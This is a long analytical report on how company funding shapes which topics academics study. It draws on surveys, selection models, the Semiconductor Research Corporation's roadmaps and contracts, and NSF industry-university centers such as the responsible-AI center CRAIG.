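Mancuso and Broström's results from Sweden are harder to explain by money alone. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued 21 targeted calls between 2011 and 2018, received 1,234 applications and funded 152. Mancuso and Broström measured how similar each applicant's papers were to the call, from five years before it to five years after. They compared applicants with Swedish scientists who hadn't applied but had similar publication records and seniority, and whose earlier papers were about as similar to the call.

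Applicants moved toward the call's topic by 0.12 standard deviations more than non-applicants. But applicants who lost moved by almost exactly the same amount, and the difference between winners and losers was not statistically significant. A funder that looked only at its winners might have credited its grants for their papers' move toward its topic.

Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing a proposal can itself change a scientist's topic. Applicants read about the topic, find collaborators and come up with ideas, and some who don't win funding do the work anyway with other money. If so, a company could influence the research of more professors than it funds by getting many of them to write proposals on its theme. Alternatively, the applicants may have applied because they already planned to work on the topic. The two groups had followed similar trends before the calls, which counts against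 this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because plans that scientists hadn't acted on wouldn't show up in their earlier papers.

### What professors with company funding say

Surveys measure company money more directly, but less rigorously. *Scientist's Industry Engagement and the Research Agenda* (Blandinières and Pellens, 2021) uses a 2011 survey, with a response rate of 27 percent, to analyze answers from 1,331 German professors in science, engineering and medicine. About 12 percent of them were in mathematics or computer science. On average, companies provided 9 percent of the professors' external funding. Among the 42 percent who had any company funding, the average was 22 percent.

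The professors rated ten possible reasons for choosing a research theme. Blandinières and Pellens focused on two, the prospect of transferring knowledge or technology and the chance to contribute to discussions among scientists. The professors also rated how important different funders were for starting new topics. The table shows what share of professors called each item important, and how that share differed for professors who got 10 percentage points more of their external funding from companies. The estimated differences take into account the professor's field, university, career stage and other funding.

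| Item | All professors | Difference with 10 points more company funding |
|---|---|---|
| Choose themes for knowledge or technology transfer | 17% | +4.0 points |
| Choose themes to contribute to scientific discussion | 85% | −1.7 points |
| Companies are important for funding new topics | 16% | +8.3 points |
| The German Science Foundation is important for funding new topics | 76% | No significant difference |

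The largest difference is the least informative, because professors who already get money from companies will say that companies are an important source of money whether or not the companies influence their choice of topic. The first two rows are more useful because they concern the professors' reasons. They suggest that professors with company funding pay more attention to practical use and, to a smaller degree, less attention to what other scientists are discussing. Most professors who cared about transfer (83 percent) also cared about scientific discussion.

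These results don't show that company money changed anyone's priorities. Professors who care about applications are more likely to seek and get company sponsors, so the priorities may have come first. Blandinières and Pellens acknowledge that their estimates may be too high because they surveyed each professor only once. To address this, they used a statistical method that constructs a substitute for an outside cause from irregularities in the data. The results were similar, and they concluded that selection did not explain them. I find this only mildly reassuring, because the method relies on assumptions about the data instead of a real event that gave some professors more company money than others, and the result for scientific discussion failed one of the standard checks. The survey also recorded professors' reasons for choosing topics, and two professors can give the same reason for very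 different topics.

In 1996, David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey of life scientists at US universities. Blandinières and Pellens report that it also found a link between industry funding and considering commercial potential when choosing topics. This survey doesn't show that the funding caused the difference either, since scientists interested in products already had more reason to work with companies.

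### Company money and novelty

A shift toward companies' interests doesn't have to make research narrower. The sociologist James Evans studied more than 18,000 papers on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a flowering plant that geneticists use as a standard model. He mapped the papers' connections by theme, method and citation, then compared their funding. Government-funded papers tended to cluster around established themes and theories, according to *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (University of Chicago, 2010). Industry-funded papers more often explored unusual combinations of genes, new techniques, or biological processes that nobody had examined.

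Evans's explanation is that other scientists decide who gets government grants, so applicants have little reason to leave the theories their reviewers work on. Companies want discoveries they can use and care less about how these fit into a theory. He concluded that industry pushes scientists "to know less about more" and warned that deep theoretical understanding could suffer if government support declined too far.

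This fits the German survey, in which professors with more company funding were slightly less likely to choose topics because other scientists were discussing them. That could be seen as either independence from academic fashion or a loss of scientific relevance. In AI safety, for example, a truck company might pay for work on an unusual road hazard that no academic benchmark includes. The funding would steer the research, but it could also add something useful.

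Evans compared papers, though, and did not test whether company money made individual scientists more adventurous. Scientists who already liked unusual projects may have been more willing to work with companies, or companies may have looked for them.

### How a field can shift when nobody changes topic

All of these studies run into selection, usually as a problem for the analysis. The philosophers Holman and Bruner instead treated it as the thing to be explained. Their 2017 model shows how a company could mislead a scientific community without corrupting any scientist in it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, describe how it works:

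1. Scientists choose between two options, such as two treatments. Each scientist tests the one that looks better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.
2. Scientists use different methods, so some are more likely than others to get results that favor a company's product. None of them is cheating.
3. The company funds the scientists whose methods favor its product by more than some threshold. The money makes them more productive.
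4. Some scientists leave the community and new ones enter.

Suppose one lab's method favors a company's drug in 40 percent of studies and another lab's method favors it in 60 percent. If each lab runs 10 studies, 10 of the 20 results favor the drug. If the company then pays the second lab to run 30 more, 28 of the 50 results favor it, or 56 percent, although neither lab has changed its methods. In Holman and Bruner's simulations of 20 scientists, this kind of funding pulled the community away from the better option, and more easily when the scientists' methods varied more.

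One real example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Some researchers believed these drugs would prevent heart attacks and others doubted it, so companies could simply fund the believers. By the time studies showed the drugs were dangerous, thousands of patients had died.

Holman and Bruner modelled methods and conclusions, but the same mechanism can be applied to topics. In a hypothetical field, 10 academics work on verification and 10 on harms from deployed systems, and each writes two papers a year. A company then funds the verification researchers, who each start writing three. Every ten years half of each group retires, and universities fill the vacancies in proportion to the number of papers written on each topic. The numbers of researchers below are rounded.

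| Stage | Verification researchers | Harms researchers | Verification papers per year | Harms papers per year | Verification's share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Company funding begins | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| After 10 years | 11 | 9 | 33 | 18 | 65% |
| After 20 years | 12 | 8 | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| After 30 years | 13 | 7 | 39 | 14 | 74% |

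Nobody in this field changes topic. At first the company's money only adds papers, because harms researchers write as many as before. Once universities hire, it displaces harms research, because the number of posts is fixed and committees reward the topic with more papers. If the company leaves after 30 years, verification's share of papers drops to 65 percent (26 of 40) and stays there, because each round of hiring reproduces the existing mix. Selection could produce the kind of topic bias researchers have found in social media research without any company asking a scientist to do anything different.

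The example assumes that universities count papers without regard to topic. A university that wanted to keep both subjects could reserve posts for each, and the shift in researchers would stop. The example also assumes that funding raises output by half, which is probably too much. Studies of grants reviewed by Mancuso and Broström find smaller effects, with about two extra papers over six years for winners in Chile and no clear increase in Turin. With a smaller boost, the mix would shift in the same direction but more slowly.

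### Does the company need to know whom to fund?

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto objected that the company in Holman and Bruner's model can see in advance how likely each scientist is to get favorable results, which no real company could know. They built a version in which the company has to learn this. It funds some of 100 scientists, sees their results, and becomes more likely to fund those whose results were favorable. About half the time it chooses at random, so that it doesn't commit too early to someone who was merely lucky.

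Over 400 rounds, the company could still prevent the scientists from agreeing on the correct answer. When methods varied widely, it could even lead most of them to the wrong one. The company in this model can fund as many scientists as it likes, so the simulations are weak evidence of what a single $150,000 membership would do.

The objection matters less for topics than for results. A company that wants favorable findings has to guess which methods will produce them, but one that wants more verification research can find professors who work on it by reading the titles of their papers. Torc knew which Stanford researchers worked on stress testing before it joined.

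The two models also lead to different remedies. Holman and Bruner found that an independent funder that rewards productivity makes the problem worse, because the company's money has already made the scientists it funds more productive. A funder that ignored company-funded work when judging scientists did counteract the company, but Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real funder could reliably tell which work to ignore. In their simulations, a second funder that chose scientists at random made it harder for the company to move the consensus. They recommend studying lotteries among proposals that have passed a quality check. In the example above, giving extra money to harms researchers would work faster than a lottery, but the funder would have to decide which topics deserve more attention.

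### Selection is usually cheaper than redirection

Myers estimates that a sponsor might have to offer an established biomedical scientist an extra $1.2 million a year to change topic slightly. A company could use the same amount to support about 14 Stanford graduate students, at roughly $84,000 each, in groups that already study what it wants. A single $150,000 theme fee would cover one student and part of another if the center spent everything left after Stanford's 8 percent charge on students.

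The gap is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because part of the $1.2 million pays for the extra research a scientist does with a larger grant. But a sponsor has little reason to pay more if a scientist who already works on a similar topic would do the same project for an ordinary grant.

A company that funds researchers who already work on its topic may be paying for research that would have happened anyway. This approach also requires that someone already works on the topic. If no professor at a center studies how a truck's planning software fails in fog, the company has to persuade someone to start, or pay for a newcomer who will. Companies are therefore most likely to redirect academics toward problems that are new to them but close to their existing work.

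Selection is also harder to detect, because if a university asked its professors whether they had changed topics to please a sponsor, they could all truthfully say no.

### Students and new hires

Students should in principle be easier to steer than professors. Changing topic is hard largely because scientists build up specialized knowledge, equipment and habits over a career, and a first-year student has little of these. The student also has to pick a topic anyway. If a professor has company money for one project and nothing for another, the student may take the funded project without turning down an alternative. Mancuso and Broström note Broström's warning elsewhere that students who depend entirely on a supervisor's grants can get locked into projects that are too tightly defined.

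A student's first choice of topic can also last, because changing topic becomes more expensive later. A company that pays for a few years of a student's training might therefore influence decades of research. But many students will leave for industry and take their skills with them, which may be what a company that joined to recruit mainly wants.

The evidence on age is weaker than this reasoning, and some of it points the other way. In Sweden, the lack of any extra shift among grant winners was particularly striking for junior scientists and for men. In Germany, professors who had held their posts longer were slightly more likely to choose topics for their transfer potential, but that result was only weakly significant. Neither study tested students. The Swedish applicants led their own projects, and even a "junior" one could have been publishing for many years.

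New professors may change the mix of research topics more than new students do, because a professor can stay for decades and train students of their own. Earlier research that Myers cites found that when a prominent scientist dies unexpectedly, researchers from neighboring fields move into the subject. This suggests that established scientists can keep others out of a field, and that openings matter as well as money. A company that pays for a new post could therefore have much more influence than one that gives the same money to a professor who has worked on one problem for twenty years. This is untested, because none of these studies followed students or new professors from the day they arrived.

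## The chip industry's research consortium

In 1982 a group of US chip companies set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a nonprofit that collects annual fees from its members and spends most of the money on university research those members want. In 1991 it supported more than half of all "silicon-related generic research" at US universities, according to the National Science Foundation (1991). "Generic" presumably means work that many companies can use, rather than the design of one company's product. By that year SRC had committed over $150 million, or roughly $17 million a year, compared with the estimated $750,000 a year that companies pay Stanford's Center for AI Safety. If company money can change which topics an academic field studies, the effect should be visible here.

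### Why competitors shared the cost

*New Roles for Universities in Information Technology R&D* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1985) described the consortium's first three years. Chip companies worried that their laboratories had drifted toward short-term problems and often duplicated one another's work, while Japanese competitors coordinated their research. The companies were also hiring away the professors and graduate students who would have trained the next generation of engineers. Robert Noyce of Intel compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone overuses a shared resource because nobody has a reason to preserve it. A company that paid to train students on its own would have lost many of them to its rivals.

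SRC grew from 10 member companies to 40 by September 1984. Fees started at $60,000 a year and rose with the value of the chips a company sold or bought. But all members had the same privileges, unlike at Stanford, where a higher tier buys more themes. SRC's money also reaches professors differently, through sponsored research contracts.

### From roadmap to contract

In the early years, SRC's industrial board members and a technical advisory board of company representatives set eight research areas, including device fabrication, design automation, packaging and manufacturing. For longer-term topics, such as chips made of gallium arsenide instead of silicon, SRC held workshops where professors and company engineers began with a broad list of needs and agreed on priorities.

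This planning method later grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, according to the National Medal of Technology citation that accompanies Warren's *Semiconductor Research Corporation*. The roadmap projected the performance that chips would need to reach in future years and listed the technical obstacles. SRC now works from two newer documents. The first is the 2030 Decadal Plan, which SRC published with the Semiconductor Industry Association in January 2021 to identify what the industry needs. Its five subjects are smart sensing, memory and storage, communication, security, and energy-efficient computing (Hadland, 2023, *New Roadmap Identifies Critical Semiconductor Research Priorities*). The second is a more detailed roadmap, first released in October 2023, that sets out how to meet those needs.

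The Semiconductor Research Corporation's 2024 *Packaging (PKG) Call for Research* shows how a need becomes a research project. Packaging here means connecting chips to each other and to power, and protecting them.

1. Member companies identify topics of common interest from the plan and the roadmap. SRC puts these in a list of research needs and gives each one a code.
2. Researchers have four weeks to submit a one-page proposal, called a white paper. They must say which codes it covers and how the work would be useful to members.
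3. Researchers whose white papers succeed write full proposals, and SRC announces the winners about five months after the first deadline.
4. Winners get up to $105,000 a year, including overhead. A project normally lasts three years, but members review it and decide on renewal every year.
5. Company engineers talk to the researchers at least every four to eight weeks, and SRC receives drafts of papers 60 days before publication.

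Members of the Semiconductor Research Corporation both define the research needs and select the research that best meets them, according to Boise State University's page about the consortium for its researchers. This gives members more control than an affiliate program normally does, and it resembles the energy agreements that let sponsors choose among faculty proposals.

SRC's formal criteria put scientific merit first and novelty second. The packaging call doesn't list usefulness to members as a separate criterion, although researchers have to explain it in the white paper. A separate criterion is hardly necessary because a proposal that matches no topic code is unlikely to reach scoring. Peer review comes after the list of eligible topics is written, so even strict review can't undo steering at that earlier stage.

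The contracts also look too small to redirect many established professors, if engineers respond to funding like the biomedical scientists Myers studied. At $105,000 a year, a project pays for roughly one graduate student, so SRC probably relies mostly on selecting professors whose work already fits its goals.

Professors also help write the list. Two Purdue University professors were vice-chairs of chapters in the 2023 roadmap. One of them, Ganesh Subbarayan, worked on the packaging chapter and already co-directed an SRC-funded packaging center. In September 2026, Purdue announced a new SRC award for packaging research (*Purdue leads a team of five universities to receive $4.05 million*, 2026). None of this is improper, since it makes sense to ask the people who know the subject best. But a professor who helps get a problem onto the list can later apply for money to solve it, so some priorities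 that seem to come from companies may have started with academics.

The roadmap can also influence research that members don't pay for. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) timed the October 2025 second edition to coincide with annual planning in both government and industry. If a federal agency then funds a topic because the roadmap includes it, a count of SRC's own contracts would not show this influence.

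### How much silicon research there was before

Evidence from the time suggests that SRC's supporters exaggerate how little universities taught about semiconductors when Larry Sumney began to lead it. According to a Chip History Center tribute to Sumney, "no university taught semiconductors as a discipline" then, and only a few offered even one course.

SRC's first call drew 166 proposals from 63 universities. Some applicants may have been physicists or chemists trying something new, but at least some had almost certainly worked on semiconductors before. In North Carolina, a state-funded microelectronics center linked several universities. By 1984, those universities had over 150 professors in related subjects, only about 30 of whom had arrived since 1980. Nobody seems to have counted how much academic chip research existed before SRC, but it was probably small and scattered.

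The growth of SRC's own program is better documented. The figures for the 1980s come from the Office of Technology Assessment, and the 2007 totals from the Chip History Center's *SRC 25th Anniversary*.

| Period | Universities | Faculty and research staff | Students | University research funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| 1983 | More than 30 | About 100 | 125 | $10 million |
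| May 1984 | 34 | 125 | 202 | $12.3 million |
| Total, 1982 to 2007 | Not given | More than 1,200 | More than 5,500 | Nearly $1 billion |

The last row counts everyone who had ever taken part, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. If a typical student stayed four years, 5,500 students over 25 years would average about 880 at a time, more than four times as many as in May 1984.

The spending total is also uncertain. Business Wire's *Semiconductor Industry Expands Multi-Million Dollar University Research* (2004) put SRC's investment since 1982 at more than half a billion dollars. Reaching nearly a billion by 2007 would have required very fast growth, unless the 2004 figure was a loose minimum or the 2007 figure included government money.

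### What "more than half" can tell us

The National Science Foundation's statement is the best evidence that SRC became large relative to its field, but it appears in the description of a $2.5 million award to SRC and may well repeat what SRC wrote in its application. It includes no method or dollar total, and "supports" could include projects that SRC only partly funded.

Even knowing the exact share of academic silicon research that SRC supported would leave a wide range of possible effects. If the share was 55 percent, the amount of research without SRC could have been anywhere from 45 percent of the actual total, if none of the researchers it supported had worked on silicon, to the full total, if they had all found other money. SRC could therefore have multiplied the amount of silicon research by as much as 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2, or it could have changed nothing.

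The second extreme is unlikely, because the 1980s figures show students entering the program quickly and other funders would have had to find an extra $17 million a year. The true effect could exceed the upper limit if SRC's money attracted other grants. At the University of Illinois, for example, support from SRC and NASA led to the first center at the Coordinated Science Laboratory, according to the laboratory's *Sizing Up the Competition* (2017). SRC also made the laboratory a lead institution for the design of reliable chips. This is one laboratory's account of events three decades earlier, but it suggests that SRC's contracts could build lasting groups as well as pay for single projects.

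Early funding also fits the idea that SRC chose universities already working on the subject. In January 1985, four of the 34 funded universities (Cornell, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley) held 44 percent of the $13.6 million in contracts. The other 30 averaged about $250,000 each. SRC deliberately funded some universities with less experience in the subject. Its money is more likely to have changed what professors studied there, but no study followed individual professors to find out.

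### Whether other research shrank

One reason to think SRC added to university research is that much of its money was new to universities. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that SRC substantially increased the total funding for basic semiconductor research. Erich Bloch, SRC's former chairman, estimated that the whole industry spent $35 million to $50 million a year on basic research. SRC had about $12 million for universities in 1984, or about a quarter to a third of that amount.

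Part of this may have been research that moved from company laboratories to universities. Warren describes SRC as a response to the rising cost of company laboratories, and the National Academies' *Findings*, from the early 2000s, noted that many of the large industrial laboratories behind earlier advances had closed or changed their strategies. If a company paid a university for work that its own staff would otherwise have done, the university's research grew without increasing the total amount of research.

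SRC would have displaced other university research mainly by drawing people away from it. Professors can supervise only so many students, and the supply of students was also a problem. The National Academies cited SRC records showing a significant drop in electrical engineering graduates after 1988. Suppose a department has 100 graduate students, 20 of whom work on silicon. If the department shrinks to 80 students while new contracts raise the silicon group to 30, the number working on everything else falls from 80 to 50, even though SRC never asked anyone to stop studying anything. But without SRC, some of those 30 students might have left engineering, since one of its aims was to attract people to the field.

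The available figures are strong evidence that academic silicon research grew. Because they cover only the people SRC funded, they are weak evidence of what happened to the rest of electrical engineering.

### Short horizons and work beyond silicon

The Office of Technology Assessment worried that closer ties with industry would subtly change which topics academics chose and make them look for quicker results. It asked who would study subjects of no direct interest to companies. SRC's early projects aimed at commercially relevant results within three to five years, even though the companies had founded SRC partly to escape their own short-term thinking. This suggests that the concern about quicker results was justified.

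Devices beyond standard silicon had received some attention, as in the gallium arsenide workshops, and became much more prominent as the industry approached the limits of CMOS, the standard technology for building silicon chips. In 1998 SRC's subsidiary MARCO began running the Focus Center Research Program, which used money from companies and the Department of Defense to fund long-range university research. The first two centers, at Georgia Tech and Berkeley, worked on connections within chips and on system design. Carnegie Mellon and MIT opened centers in 2001, and UCLA had opened a fifth by 2004.

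MIT's center studied how far CMOS could shrink and explored entirely new devices. UCLA's center worked on new materials for both. In fiscal 2004 the government provided $10 million of the program's $29 million and companies paid for most of it, which is evidence that companies will fund some research they can't sell soon. But they had a strong commercial reason to look further ahead. The National Academies warned at the time that progress could slow once manufacturers could no longer keep shrinking components.

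The delay might still have mattered. If academics had set the priorities in the 1980s, they might have given alternatives to silicon more attention, or they might have considered those alternatives hopeless. Federal agencies also funded semiconductor physics in those years, so SRC didn't set the whole field's priorities.

### The centers that run today

Several programs followed the Focus Center program. In 2018, 11 companies and the Pentagon's DARPA began the Joint University Microelectronics Program (JUMP), with six centers, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor Research Corporation releases $26M in new research funds*. Its successor, JUMP 2.0, started in January 2023 and funds seven centers for up to five years. DARPA's *JUMP 2.0* lists the themes and their lead universities.

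| JUMP 2.0 theme | Lead university |
|---|---|
| Cognition (AI systems and architectures) | Georgia Tech |
| Communications and connectivity | Columbia |
| Intelligent sensing to action | Georgia Tech |
| Distributed computing | Illinois |
| Intelligent memory and storage | UC San Diego |
| Advanced integration and packaging | Penn State |
| Energy-efficient devices | Cornell |

The Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0 (JUMP 2.0) Research Announcement* (2021) shows that the sponsors fixed these seven themes before any professor applied. Each proposed center had to address one of them. Teams had more freedom within a theme, since each center set an overarching challenge and the technical goals by which sponsors would judge it. A Governing Council chose the winners, and the sponsors reserved the right to redirect centers after two and a half years,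 in mid-2025.

Each center can get $5 million to $7 million a year, so seven centers would cost $175 million to $245 million over five years. NNCI, a network of university nanotechnology facilities, puts the total at $230 million. The Penn State center received $32.7 million. This is enough to pay for whole research groups, and the research is aimed eight to twelve years ahead, much further than SRC's early projects.

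JUMP 2.0 also required at least a quarter of each center's professors to be new to SRC, and at least a quarter to be early in their careers. If sponsors can steer newcomers more easily than established professors, these quotas could give them more influence over the field's future than their budget suggests. SRC said it wanted to encourage new ideas and people, and the quotas may also keep a small circle of familiar professors from getting all the money.

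Security was one of the Decadal Plan's five priorities, but none of the seven centers focuses mainly on it. The centers may still study security as part of their work on memory or communications.

### A narrower list in 2026

Governments, like companies, can end research programs they fund. SRC planned a large expansion with public money, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department awarded it $285 million for an institute on digital twins, which are computer models of physical objects such as chips or factory equipment. On December 10, 2025, the government ended the contract "for convenience". A spokesperson quoted in Plant Services' *$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled* (2025) said the institute had met all its performance targets.

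In 2026 SRC started the Semiconductor and Packaging Advanced Research Consortium (SPARC). The industry journalist Mark LaPedus reported that its first 21 projects are worth more than $13 million and address priorities that member companies identified. The team led by Purdue holds almost a third of that money.

The consortium's list of research topics appears to have become shorter. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC, 2024) announced calls in packaging, manufacturing materials and processes, computer-aided design and test, hardware security, and environment, safety and health. Tel Aviv University's *2027 SPARC Solicitation for SRC Projects Program* (2026) lists three topics for the latest round: analog and mixed-signal chips, advanced packaging, and manufacturing and device technology. Security and environmental safety no longer have their own headings, so a professor who studies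 attacks on chips no longer has an obvious place to apply in this solicitation. Both subjects could continue under the new headings, since research on safer chemicals could count as manufacturing technology, and SRC may fund them elsewhere.

SPARC also requires universities or other partners to cover at least 20 percent of each project, in cash or in kind. If SRC calculates this on its standard award of $150,000 a year, they must contribute at least $30,000 a year. Meeting this requirement could displace some work on other subjects.

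### Shared problems and unwelcome findings

SRC's members compete to sell chips, but they all want chips that are faster, use less power and cost less to make, so one academic advance can help dozens of companies. The members of an AI safety center may want very different things. Torc wants trucks that recognize unusual objects, while a consulting firm may want to reassure its clients about chatbots. They would have fewer needs in common and find it harder to agree on a list like SRC's, though a center with three members could cater to each separately.

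SRC's research also seldom threatened its members. A company that learns its transistors waste power can use the finding, and its competitors learn of the problem at the same time. But an AI developer could lose customers or face a lawsuit if its model is found to help criminals or discriminate against job applicants. SRC's history therefore provides little evidence about whether sponsors would support research on harms from their own products.

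The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC)'s hardware security program paid academics to work on weaknesses in the kind of product that its members make. Its environmental program dealt with harm from production, and its 2024 call for packaging research also encouraged replacements for persistent chemicals and potent greenhouse gases. Member companies had reasons to want this work, because the whole industry shares these problems and a replacement helps all of them. They have less to gain from research that measures how much the old chemicals harmed workers or neighbors.

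In AI safety, the closest match to the chip consortium's research is technical work that many companies need, such as verifying neural networks in vehicles and aircraft. A consortium could expand that work by publishing a list of needs and funding the professors who respond. But safety researchers disagree about which problems belong to their field, so whoever wrote the list would have to decide whether to include discrimination, or the loss of control over very capable systems, before anyone submitted a proposal.

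## Centers where member companies vote on projects

In the Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers, a program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), professors write proposals and member companies then vote on them, whereas the chip consortium's members list topics before professors apply. More than 80 of these centers are active, according to Ohio State University's *Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG)*, and CRAIG is the only one that works exclusively on responsible AI. The program's rules are public, so readers can check which decisions about individual projects companies control and which ones professors keep.

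### Fees and votes

The National Science Foundation's *Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers Program (IUCRC)* lets companies, government agencies and nonprofits join its centers. A full member has one vote, and an associate member pays half the fee for half a vote. At least 90 percent of the fees must go to the direct costs of research. For the first five years, NSF pays each participating university $150,000 a year for administration.

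A company can buy several memberships but never gets more than two votes. In NSF's worked example, one company pays $150,000 of a center's $625,000 in fees (24 percent) and holds 2 of 9.5 votes (21 percent). Without the cap it would hold 3 of 10.5, or 29 percent. A corporation can get around the cap by joining through two divisions, which count as separate members if each has its own tax number.

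NSF also bans any voting method that would let one member fund its favorite project without any support from other members, an arrangement it regards as contract work.

### From a one-page proposal to a vote

The bylaws of CITeR (2024), a center for research on identification technology such as fingerprint and face recognition, describe how proposals reach the members. The National Science Foundation's *Sample First IAB Meeting Agenda* describes the meeting itself. ("IAB" stands for industry advisory board, on which every member has one representative.) Together they give this sequence:

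1. Professors submit one-page proposals. CITeR won't consider a project that closely resembles research they already have funding for.
2. Members comment on the proposals. The center's directors then choose which ones go forward, taking into account the members' interest, the range of topics and researchers, collaboration between universities, and the center's mission.
3. Professors present up to ten projects at a two-day meeting. Members fill out a form after each presentation, giving their level of interest and their feedback.
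4. Professors and members can discuss the forms the next morning. The professors then leave, and the members vote with only NSF staff in the room.
5. The center funds the projects in order of rank until the money runs out.

The rule against duplicates in the first step makes fees more likely to fund additional research instead of paying twice for the same work. A professor could still drop an unfunded idea to write a proposal that members would like better.

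Members' comments may matter as much as their votes. A professor who learns that most members find a topic dull can rewrite or withdraw the proposal, and the vote count will not reflect this.

### What the director can still decide

The National Science Foundation's *Membership Agreement*, which members can't renegotiate, says that the board "primarily makes recommendations", but the foundation's *Joining a Center* says that the board "ranks and selects research projects".

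Under CITeR's bylaws, the directors control the budget and decide which proposals reach a vote. But the center can fund a project only if the board recommends it, so directors can't spend fees on a topic that members have rejected. A professor who still wants to study that topic has to find other money.

Companies also influence a center before its members vote on any projects. To get a planning grant, each participating university needs letters of interest from at least nine potential members. The universities then hold a workshop with those organizations to draft a research roadmap. Professors who dislike the roadmap can stay out, which selects for researchers willing to work on industry's problems before anyone submits a proposal.

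As at Stanford, directors depend on membership renewals. To qualify for NSF support, a new center with several universities needs at least three full memberships per university. According to McGowen's *Metrics from the IUCRC Evaluation Project* (2017), members stay for 3.8 years on average, and those who find the research relevant are more likely to say they will renew.

### A center for making medicines

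The Center for Pharmaceutical Processing Research (CPPR) studies how to turn drug ingredients into finished medicines. Steve Nail and Dane Kildsig founded it at Purdue in 1995, and it was the program's first center for pharmaceutical products, according to CPPR's *History*. It has since moved to the University of Connecticut. UConn Today lists Purdue, Minnesota and Puerto Rico as the other universities in the center. Companies that pay an annual fee get a vote on the board.

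At the center's meeting in May 2025, more than 60 company scientists, professors and students heard progress reports and new proposals, and the board then voted on funding, according to CPPR. The center has funded a project on amorphous solid dispersions in Lynne Taylor's group at Purdue. These mixtures, usually of a drug and a polymer, keep the drug from forming crystals, which dissolve more slowly. Dana Moseson, a researcher in the group, studied which ways of formulating and processing the mixture make crystals more likely to form.

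Almost any drug company could use that result. It also fits the center's aims, which CPPR's *Research* describes as less trial and error in formulation and a shorter time to market. The center doesn't appear to publish rejected proposals, so readers can't check whether members turned down one that professors cared about more.

The vote may matter less here than the center's scope. Members of a center for drug processing choose among processing projects. They never vote on a study of whether a new drug works better than an old one, because nobody would propose that study there.

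### An AI center and its first projects

NSF awarded the funding for CRAIG in August 2025, according to the Translational Data Analytics Institute's *TDAI Affiliate Faculty to Lead New NSF-Funded Center on Responsible AI* (2025). Dennis Hirsch, a law professor at Ohio State, leads the center, and Baylor, Northeastern and Rutgers are partners. It now has 11 industry members and is funding four projects in 2026-27. Three of the projects are about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

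| Project | Lead researcher's field | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Guard | Computer science | Auditing which data agents access, using rules in ordinary language |
| AgentFuzz | Computer science | Automated attacks that look for security flaws in agents |
| Runtime governance | Computer science | Making agents respect the priority of different instructions, and recording their decisions |
| Lean tools | Business | Using methods from operations management to spread responsible AI within companies |

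The first three would count as safety research under most definitions, and AgentFuzz is a form of red-teaming. Companies that mostly use AI, such as insurers and a steelmaker, are helping pay for technical work on safety.

CRAIG says its research covers technical solutions, management, law and ethics, and social science. Going by the titles, three of the projects are technical and one is about management. None is mainly about law and ethics or social science, although a law professor runs the center.

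This could mean that members prefer tools they can use, but four projects are too few to tell. If each project were equally likely to fall into any of the four categories, all four would fall into two or fewer about 34 percent of the time (88 of 256 combinations). The center also doesn't list the proposals that lost, so nobody may have submitted one on law. And AI agents were a popular subject everywhere by 2026, so professors might have proposed these projects even if the center had no member companies.

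All four lead researchers work at Ohio State, a pattern that chance explains less well. If the four universities were equally likely to win each project, one of them would win all four less than 2 percent of the time. Ohio State may have submitted more proposals because it leads the center. Several members are also headquartered in or near Columbus, where the university is, and companies that want to recruit students may prefer to support a nearby lab. Membership can therefore affect where research happens as well as what it is about.

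CRAIG charges large companies $50,000 for two votes and smaller ones $25,000 for one. If all 11 members paid the $50,000 fee once, the center would collect $550,000. At least $495,000 of that would go to research, or about $124,000 per project, enough for one or two graduate students. Like the chip consortium's contracts, that is probably too little to redirect an established professor, but it could easily determine which of a professor's existing ideas a student works on.

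Basl, who represents one of the partner universities, said in Northeastern Global News that companies might want such a center because they have the staff to comply with existing laws but not to work out the harder questions. The center would therefore start from "industry challenges" and bring in academics to help solve them, Basl said. By this account, professors choose how to approach problems that the companies have chosen.

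### Seats without votes

Other AI centers have offered companies a seat on a board without describing any vote. Stanford's Center for AI Safety offered such a seat in 2024 to members that paid $300,000, six times CRAIG's full fee. A company with only a seat has to persuade the professors, who can turn it down. CRAIG's members get less individual access for their money, but they have a defined share of the decision. If all 11 are full members, each has 2 of 22 votes, or 9 percent.

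NSF's own program also has a non-voting membership. A startup founded by one of a center's professors can pay the fee as an affiliate but can't vote, because the professor might otherwise help choose projects that benefit the startup.

### What the program's evaluation measured

NSF began to evaluate the centers in the 1980s, and a team at North Carolina State University ran the national surveys for most of the program's history. The surveys were designed mainly to help the centers improve. According to the IUCRC Evaluation Project's *National Reports*, members reported their satisfaction and the benefits they received, while professors reported their satisfaction and commitment and made suggestions. Some professors and students also answered questions about their careers. This description doesn't indicate that the surveys tracked whether professors had changed topic.

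McGowen's figures for 2015-16 give some indication of how much pooling dilutes a company's wishes. Members considered roughly two fifths of their center's projects irrelevant to their own needs, and about another two fifths relevant but not a high priority. Only about a fifth were so important that the member would almost certainly have done a similar project itself, or paid for one, within a couple of years.

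So a typical member votes in a center where many of the projects are of no use to it. This is strong evidence that individual companies don't each get what they want, but weaker evidence about whether members steer research as a group, because a project that one member finds irrelevant may be another's favorite. Only about 40 percent of members usually answered the survey, and those who did may have been more satisfied than the rest.

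NSF once asked researchers in a different program more directly whether taking part had changed research topics. *Cooperative Science* (Johnson and Tornatzky, 1984) surveyed researchers on 118 projects that each paired a university scientist with a company scientist, and had a 96 percent response rate. Among the university scientists, 48 percent said that taking part had changed research topics at their institution "a lot" or "some", while 30 percent of the company scientists said the same of their companies.

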